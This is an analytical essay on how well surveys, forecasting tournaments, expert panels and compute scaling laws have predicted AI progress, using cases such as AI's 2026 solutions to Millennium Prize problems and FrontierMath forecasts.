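The method explains part of this. Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved it. Because the fitted curves start at zero on the day of the survey, the result can't be a date in the past. If 40% of respondents think a task is already feasible and the other 60% expect it in about six years, the average curve reaches 50% about a year and a half after the survey. With fewer than 100 answers per task in 2022, chance could also move a date by a year or so in either direction. These dates therefore don't show that AI couldn't yet do the task, but so many late answers do suggest that many AI researchers had not kept up with what systems outside their own speciality could do.

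The 2023 round added seven tasks. Respondents thought there was at least a 50% chance each that by 2028 AI could build a payment processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further for a new purpose), both without human help. Coding agents can do both in 2026. As with the essay, respondents correctly expected progress but predicted it somewhat too late. The forecast for another new task, in mathematics, turned out very differently.

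### The forecast of 2054

This task was to solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and only one had been solved when the survey ran. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median estimate in the December 2024 round was about 2054.

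On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's internal Claude models. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is one of the Millennium problems. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. In September, OpenAI had published a solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Survey respondents had expected such a solution to take about 29 years, but it took less than two.

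A median of 2054 still leaves some chance of an early result, about 4% by November 2026 if the chance per year is constant. A 4% forecast for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1.

Alpöge guided the work, at least until Claude got ahead of him near the end. Human guidance played a much smaller part in results that OpenAI released on 6 October. The company had given a model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and reported solutions or progress on 372. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counted 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 90 of the 372 were on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, and Leech and colleagues rate at least three as worthy of a Fields Medal, the field's most prestigious award.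 By the time the paper was written, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues describe as normal for research mathematics.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, provides a longer view by ranking open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

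### Why the forecast was so far off

The survey's wording can't account for much of the error. Fixed-year questions produce later dates, but halving the expected wait to correct for this would still have put the forecast at about 2039.

The respondents were experts in AI, not mathematics, and may have misjudged how hard such problems are for a machine, but mathematicians were astonished too. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses in the days after OpenAI's release. Tim Santens had thought of one of the results, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite technique of his in the solutions to two problems that had seemed unrelated.

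A better explanation is that people judged difficulty for AI by difficulty for humans. In the 2023 round, respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem. Few humans can do research mathematics, so it seemed natural to put it near the end of the list. But mathematics has an advantage for AI because software can check proofs. About 42% of the October results came with a complete proof in Lean. Automatic checking lets developers reward correct reasoning during training and lets a model discard its own failed attempts. Novels have no equivalent check. This difference probably matters a great deal, although nobody has measured how much it has contributed to the progress.

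The timing made things worse because the survey ran only three months after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. Todd, who also underestimated progress in mathematics, writes that even in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Todd had given the solution of such a problem a 7% chance by December 2027, partly because Todd believed there was a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and genuinely new ideas. Todd also mentions a mistake in reading benchmark scores, which tend to follow a curve where a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Low scores can therefore hide rapid progress.

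The number of attempts may also have mattered. A respondent who imagined one system working on one great problem would not have considered a company trying 4,000 of them. OpenAI succeeded or made progress on only about 9%, but each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing on its ChatGPT Pro service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. When attempts are this cheap, even a low success rate can produce hundreds of results.

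The October results covered most broad areas of mathematics, which counts against another suggestion, that AI mainly solved unusually convenient problems. This suggestion was plausible in August, when Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that mathematicians were asking what made those problems special. AI also didn't succeed mainly by searching for counterexamples, which disprove a conjecture with a single case and made up 21% of OpenAI's results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

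Almost all forecasters missed this, whatever method they used. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), members of a smaller standing panel came closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one exception. Schmidt predicted the breakthrough in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

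The hundreds of solved problems mostly reflect one forecasting error, about how quickly reasoning models would improve at mathematics, but that error was very large and the question had an unusually clear answer.

### Selection bias, haste and the value of a large sample

A large sample averages out individual errors, but it can't remove a mistake that most respondents share. The narrow band around the 2023 headline date shows how precisely Grace and colleagues measured their respondents' average opinion. The respondents could still have disagreed with each other or been wrong.

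The most common criticism is that people who didn't respond may hold different views from those who did. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), an online summary of the results, argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey. With a 15% response rate, a view held by 60% of respondents could in principle be held by anywhere from 9% to 94% of everyone invited.

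The evidence suggests a much smaller bias. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans, so enthusiasts for the subject did not dominate the sample. A 15% response rate is also fairly normal for a survey this large. Respondents and nonrespondents could still differ in opinion in ways unrelated to the traits the team compared. But the kind of selection the critic describes is a poor explanation for the error about mathematics. People who worry about powerful AI presumably expect it sooner than others do, so having too many of them would have made the forecast too early.

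The concern that respondents answered hastily is harder to dismiss. Few had thought much about timing, and each gave dates for several unrelated milestones in one sitting. In 2023 the team discarded about 8% of the answers to the milestone questions as incomplete or invalid. Many of these gave an event a lower chance of having happened by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Answers to different questions were also inconsistent. The 2023 respondents expected machines to beat humans at *every* task, including research mathematics, by 2047. A year later, a similar group did not expect AI to solve one famous mathematical problem until about 2054.

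Repeating the same questions makes the survey more useful for tracking opinion than for predicting dates. If a question's wording makes answers ten years too late in every round, the change between rounds can still be meaningful. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for all tasks moved by one year. In the next 14 months, which included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it moved by 13 years. Grace and colleagues checked whether adding four venues in 2023 could have caused this shift, and found that respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the rest.

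## Forecasting tournaments and standing panels

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions, each with resolution criteria and a date, and the organisers later score the answers. A standing panel asks the same people new questions every month or so. Participants usually spend longer on their answers than survey respondents do, and many compete for money, which should reduce the haste that weakened the AI Impacts surveys. They have still made large errors. Most tournaments and panels since 2021 have underestimated benchmark scores, although a survey of forecasts for 2025 came close on several.

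### Early contests and the speed of benchmarks

In August 2021, a research group led by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the state of the art on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. The benchmarks were MMLU; MATH, a set of mathematics problems; Something Something v2, which tests video recognition; and a robustness test that uses CIFAR-10 images altered to fool the system.

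| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The outcomes for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Robustness was the only area where progress was slower than forecast.

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to pass 50% in 2025, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly optimistic, but it did so in 2022. The result came out on the day that settled the 2022 question, so a delay of one day would have made the recorded error much smaller, even though the models would have been improving just as fast.

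Better pay and software would probably not have prevented the error. The prizes averaged only about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide an interval could be. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast by Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, whose members could enter any distribution they liked. The MATH score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. A more likely cause of the error is that only a few models had been tested on MATH, which left almost no trend to extend. Earlier benchmarks could have guided the forecasters. On LAMBADA, a language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication, which was a good reason to give MATH a much wider interval.

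A larger tournament on Metaculus had a more mixed result. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned it in 2019, with 111 questions on benchmarks, computing hardware, the number of new research papers and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. By June 2023, 69 had clear outcomes. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of where each outcome fell in the crowd's forecast distribution. If a crowd is unbiased, about a tenth of outcomes should fall in each tenth of its distributions.

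The outcomes passed this test across all the questions combined, but not within the categories. Benchmark scores came in higher than forecast, while hardware and paper counts came in lower, and the two errors offset each other. Economic indicators were also slightly lower than forecast, but by no more than chance could explain.

These questions are only weak evidence that AI improves quickly on tests and slowly in its wider effects. Some of the hardware questions concerned a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations, not AI. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on progress. Most of the outcomes also date from before ChatGPT's release or shortly after it.

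The crowd's accuracy was poor for a tournament with prize money. About 70% of its forecasts did better than a flat distribution, which treats every value in the permitted range as equally likely. On a log score where a flat distribution gets zero and higher is better, the crowd averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Questions with more forecasters didn't have more accurate forecasts, though even the least popular had about 25 forecasters.

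### What a median can and can't correct

The 2022 tournament in which forecasters had doubted an early Olympiad gold was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It ran from June to October, with 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. On the four AI questions with known outcomes, the experts had given the actual result a higher probability every time:

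| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, and this made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot from the technologies they study, so their forecasts are more accurate when progress is fast than when it is slow.

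Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The Brier score illustrates why combining forecasts helps. Suppose three people give an event chances of 10%, 40% and 70%. If the event happens, their scores are 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, an average of 0.42, while the median forecast of 40% scores 0.36. If it doesn't happen, the average is 0.22 and the median forecast scores 0.16. The gain is 0.06 either way. In general, the average of the individual scores equals the score of the mean forecast (here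 also 40%) plus the variance of the forecasts, so combining helps most when people disagree.

Averaging forecasts helps little when everybody makes the same mistake. If all three people had given the Olympiad gold a 3% chance, their median would also have been 3%. The combined forecasts did not beat trend extrapolation. They may have beaten the no-change baseline, which individuals had failed to do, but the evidence for that is weak.

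### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In late 2024, the website AI Digest opened a survey about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. It recruited mainly through posts on X and its own newsletter, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most participants (73%) reported professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, so the group had unusually high expectations of AI.

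OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open, which raised some of the starting scores:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting score (with o3) | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real Python software | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
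| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the starting code given to the model, and a score of 1 matches a strong human solution. The outcome covers only five of the benchmark's seven problems. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its two scores aren't strictly comparable.

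Even with o3's scores as the starting point, the median forecast was closer to the actual results than the no-change baseline on all five benchmarks. The largest error was on Cybench. In their written explanations, some respondents relied on their impression that the tasks were hard instead of extending the trend, and many expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking skill.

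Participants could also give 80% intervals. The share of intervals that contained the outcome ranged from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified and averaged 81% across the five benchmarks. This is good calibration, though only 127 to 149 people gave valid intervals for each benchmark.

Respondents did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome. The survey page gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains less than a quarter of the error.

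Other questions concerned OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. These forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise if a model either helped experts develop truly new dangers or gave meaningful help to people with only basic training. Many respondents correctly argued that the first wouldn't happen, but underestimated the chance of the second.

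Respondents overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. So the survey doesn't support the generalization that forecasters are right about tests and too optimistic about everything else.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third of the 421. In a review of her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she reports that her forecasts were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had answered a week before o3 raised the FrontierMath record from about 2% to 24%. Her revenue forecast of about $17 billion, which she made by multiplying the survey's starting figure by the growth she expected, was almost as far off as the median.

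### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. Unlike AI Digest, it sought people policymakers would be likely to consult, including the most-cited AI researchers, leading economists and staff of AI companies and think tanks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

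Experts receive $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year of surveys, and everyone can win prizes based on proper scoring rules. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each and the median superforecaster spent 90. Selection bias remains possible. Of the experts who took part, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of leading AI labs made up 8% of participating experts, compared with 18% of those invited. Weighting the answers to match the invited group made little difference to the results.

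Sarma and colleagues point out that a panel can track how individuals change their minds, which may help separate real changes of opinion from noise and show who responds best to new evidence. The Delphi method also questions experts repeatedly, but they see each other's anonymous answers and move towards a consensus. This panel's results show how much the experts disagree. On questions where panelists gave a range, differences between them accounted for 51% of the total variation, and their individual uncertainty for the other 49%.

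Several of the panel's forecasts are already out of date:

| Question | When asked | Median expert | Latest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Summer 2025 | 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030 | About 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize problem | Summer 2025 | 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Solutions in September and November 2026, not yet recognised by the prize-giver |
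| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |

LiveCodeBench Pro is a collection of difficult programming problems that changes every quarter. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hard problems from the third quarter of 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. It had already reached the level the median expert had forecast for five years later. Todd, who sits on the panel, gives the score at the end of 2025 as 53%, without naming the model or the set of problems.

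The two figures may not conflict. According to a reader's comment on the institute's article, the set had only 15 hard problems, so 33% means five were solved. If Todd's figure refers to the same set, 53% means eight, which a later model or another run might have achieved. It could also come from a different quarter's problems. The commenter also notes that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two to the problems that some model could solve. With so few problems, chance alone can easily move a score by ten points. Both figures are still far above the 14% forecast for 2026.

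In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert forecast that the longest 80% time horizon would grow from about 1.5 hours when the survey began to 3.4 hours by December 2026. That would mean doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's older trend. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model that left the forecast almost out of date. The median expert also gave 2030 as the date by which there was a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would grow from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours by September 2027, so the median expert expected a sharp slowdown after 2026.

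### A solved problem that may not count

The question on the Millennium problems resolves "no" unless the Clay Mathematics Institute issues a report and a panel of mathematicians agrees that any AI assistance was important. A forecaster could therefore have been badly wrong about AI and still get an excellent score.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, checked Clay's rules before answering. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that a solution must have been in print for at least two years and be generally accepted by mathematicians. To count by the end of 2027, a solution had to be published by the end of 2025. Mayland therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

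AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis and its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem both came in late 2026, too late under the two-year rule to meet the 2027 deadline. Todd calls his own 7% forecast for 2027 "woefully off", yet it will have a Brier score of 0.005 if the answer is "no". A panelist who foresaw the breakthrough but overlooked the rule and answered 90% would score 0.81. Even an award by 2030 is uncertain, since more than seven years passed between publication and award for the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved before 2026.

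These scores will be useful for finding people who read questions carefully. Judging how well the panelists understood AI's mathematical ability would require reading their written explanations. Several low forecasts were based on the belief that language models could recombine known techniques but lacked the creativity for new mathematics. Others relied mainly on Clay's deadlines, and the events of 2026 don't count against that reasoning.

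### What the 23% figure meant

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to estimate what percentage of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of AI progress up to then. The average expert expected 23% to choose "rapid", a scenario in which AI can write a prize-winning novel, compress years of research into weeks or months, and outperform every freelance software engineer. When the institute published its first results in November 2025, it wrongly described this figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. It corrected the report later that month, after readers pointed out the error.

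An option's expected share of the vote can differ from the probability that it will win. A panelist who is sure that the vote will be 28% slow, 49% moderate and 23% rapid would answer 23% for "rapid", but would give it no chance of coming first. Another panelist might think there is a 23% chance that progress will be so dramatic that everyone votes "rapid", and that otherwise no one will. This panelist would also answer 23%, which in this case equals the probability that "rapid" wins.

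The probability could be much higher. With three options, the winner may need only slightly more than a third of the votes. If "rapid" would get either just over a third of the votes or none, an average share of 23% implies about a 69% chance of winning. The published number is therefore compatible with any probability from 0% to about 69%, and averaging over many panelists doesn't narrow this range.

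The institute used a vote because no measurement could decide which scenario had come true. Each scenario combines many abilities that may not develop together. In the slow scenario, AI systems in 2030 still rarely find new solutions to difficult problems, which is already untrue in mathematics. The rapid scenario includes household robots that repair the plumbing while washing the dishes. If AI becomes excellent at research but robots remain clumsy, the panelists in 2030 will have to decide which matters more.

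### Experts and superforecasters

Experts and superforecasters on the panel have come to hold similar views on AI. In the first three surveys, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of the forecasts where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more progress. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26% and more on 4%. The median forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem being solved by 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists also differed from each other about as rarely as expected by chance.

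One of the larger gaps concerned self-driving cars. The median expert predicted that they would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster predicted 8%. Mayland, a superforecaster, started from a share of 0.27% in late 2024 and assumed that it would double every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. He then imagined that the forecast had failed and looked for causes. Tesla might turn many existing cars into robotaxis at once, or an accident might lead to stricter rules and a year without growth.

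Superforecasters sometimes expect faster progress than experts do. They expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 45% of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%. They also expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon in 2028, while experts expected this in 2030.

The superforecasters may also be changing their minds faster than the experts. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where level 7 is comparable to credit cards, level 8 to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, closing about half the gap between them. It won't be clear whether the superforecasters were correcting an earlier error until more questions have outcomes.

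So far, the errors the two groups share have mattered more than the differences between them. Experts did better on the four AI questions from 2022, but both groups had thought each outcome unlikely. Their 2025 forecasts for FrontierMath were similar, and both were far too low.

### Why one FrontierMath forecast looked so much better

The AI Digest respondents' median for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was within one percentage point of the outcome. The expert panel expected 55% by the end of 2027, but AI had reached 94% fifteen months earlier. The institute didn't ask the panel to forecast the end of 2026, but a straight line between the panel's medians gives about 43% for that date.

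Todd probably forecast 32% for the end of 2025 and, if so, was about eight points too low. He recalls giving that figure for "by the end of 2026", which would make the error much larger, but the first date in the panel's question was 1 January 2026.

Much of the difference between the groups comes from the dates they forecast. Both groups forecast the end of 2025. The panel's median of 31% was too low, but the result fell just inside the median expert's 25th-to-75th-percentile range, which went up to 41%. Most of the panel's error came from 2026, when the score rose by more than 50 points, and AI Digest's 2025 survey didn't cover that year. On Metaculus, the question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* attracted 293 forecasters and resolved "no", but AI passed that level within the next nine months.

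The AI Digest median also benefited from errors that offset each other. Respondents who answered before o3's release were about 30% too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high. The starting score matters too, because the 24% for o3 came from OpenAI's own test, while the outcome came from Epoch AI, whose best result for o3 was 18.7%. Epoch AI measured a rise of 22 points during 2025. A respondent who expected a rise of only 16 points and added it to OpenAI's figure would have predicted 40%, which was almost exactly right despite underestimating the rise by 6 points. The panel's starting score was 19%, from Epoch AI, so its members did not have this advantage.

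Recruitment probably mattered less. AI Digest attracted people who expected rapid progress, but those among them who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate on benchmarks than the others. Todd expected more of AI than most panelists, but his forecast for the first date was close to the panel's median. For later dates, background made a bigger difference. The median member of the public expected only 50% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, compared with 75% among experts.

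How people extended the trend also mattered. Benchmark scores often follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the maximum. One panelist therefore argued that progress would speed up as scores approached 50%, while others thought the fast part was already over. A logistic curve, a common kind of S-curve, gives a rough test. Drawn through 19% in April 2025 and 40.7% at the end of the year, it reaches about 67% in mid-September 2026, while the straight line through the panel's medians reaches about 40%. The actual result was 94%, so the logistic curve removes about half of the straight line's error. The rest reflects an acceleration that was not apparent in 2025's scores.

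This comparison uses a result that panelists didn't have when they answered. Expecting an S-curve could also mislead people. In May 2025, Epoch AI's analyst thought the FrontierMath score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year and considered even 75% a reasonable forecast.

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced corrections to errors in 42% of the problems. The panel's rules require the institute to have the models tested on the April 2025 version if possible. Some correct answers may count as wrong on that version, so the official result could be lower than 94%.

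Cotra's forecasts for 2026 offer a better comparison, because she made them after seeing the 2025 results. She used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The best model scored 154 and the record had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she predicted 169 for the end of 2026. That level corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath, which she lowered to about 80% because progress tends to slow near the maximum. Her forecast was still too low, but much closer than the panel's implied 43%. She had about six more months of data than the panelists, including the jump to 40%, so her advantage may have come as much from timing as from method.

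## Predicting results from training compute

The companies that build large models also need forecasts, because their biggest training runs are too expensive to repeat. They usually train a series of much smaller models first, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the planned size. This works very well for predicting a model's prediction error, but less consistently for predicting its task scores.

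### The formula

The simplest scaling law is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

*L* is the loss, which is the log score from the first section averaged over all the tokens of a text that was not in the training data. A loss of 2.0 means the model gave the actual next token a geometric average probability of about 13.5%. *C* is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Researchers estimate it as 6 × the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) × the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. *A* sets the size of the part of the loss that more compute can remove, and *α* sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows.

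Suppose three small runs with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² operations end with losses of 2.90, 2.55 and 2.30. With *C* in units of 10²⁰, the values *E* = 1.7, *A* = 1.2 and *α* = 0.15 fit all three. With this *α*, every hundredfold increase in compute halves the removable part, from 1.2 to 0.6, then 0.3. The forecast for a run of 10²⁴ operations is therefore 1.7 + 0.3 = 2.0.

A forecaster who left out *E* would see the loss fall by 21% over the first hundredfold increase, expect another 21% and predict 1.82. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an interactive chart of training runs, includes both kinds of fit and warns that the one without *E* underestimates the loss of very large runs.

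### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known use of the method is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The prediction used only models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The final loss was very close to the fitted curve, but OpenAI showed this in a chart and did not give a numerical error.

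OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

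OpenAI predicted the average *logarithm* of the pass rate on HumanEval. This gives more weight to hard problems than the usual score does. If a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%, its ordinary average is 26%, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 10%. Because the logarithm of zero is negative infinity, OpenAI had to restrict the method to problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. The method could therefore predict how much better GPT-4 would be at things small models sometimes managed, but not which new things it would be able to do.

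One exception to the pattern was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which the model must judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. The task came from a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, and earlier models had become less accurate on it as they grew. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline in accuracy.

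Loss forecasting has since been tested on Delphi, an open series of language models of many sizes (unrelated to the Delphi survey method). *About Delphi*, a description of the models on the website of the hosting company FriendliAI, reports that a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2% of the largest model's final loss, using 300 times less compute than that model's training run. The model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, so the rule of thumb puts its training compute at 9 × 10²² operations, close to the stated 10²³.

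### Why a lower loss need not mean a higher score

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has little to do with any particular test. Multiple-choice scores are even harder to predict from loss, because they also depend on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%. A larger model is better at predicting what kind of answer belongs there, and gives them 4% and 5%. Its loss on the right answer is 0.69 lower than the small model's, but it picks the wrong answer.

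*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in five model families on twelve benchmarks by calculating how closely the models' results on each question followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between compute and the log probability of the right answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% when the right answer was compared with the wrong ones. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

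Many tasks have no smooth trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them (39%). On the others, results were noisy or flat, got worse, changed direction or jumped. The same task could also behave differently in different studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another, which used different model designs and fewer answer choices. The 39% applies to one collection of tasks and models, and averages over dozens of tasks tend to be steadier. Even so, forecasters have good reason to check that a trend exists before extending it.

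### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Sudden jumps in ability are the hardest to forecast. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. The paper collects dozens of examples. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. GPT-3 models scored near zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations.

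Another example was Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which was trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations and had no major change of design, later passed. Wei and colleagues stress that better training data can lower such thresholds.

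Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring creates most of the jumps. If an answer has *n* steps, each correct with probability *p*, and earns credit only when every step is right, the score is about *pⁿ*. This is LeCun's formula for compounding errors, with the length fixed and the model improving. With ten steps, it gives:

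| Accuracy per step | Average number of errors | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

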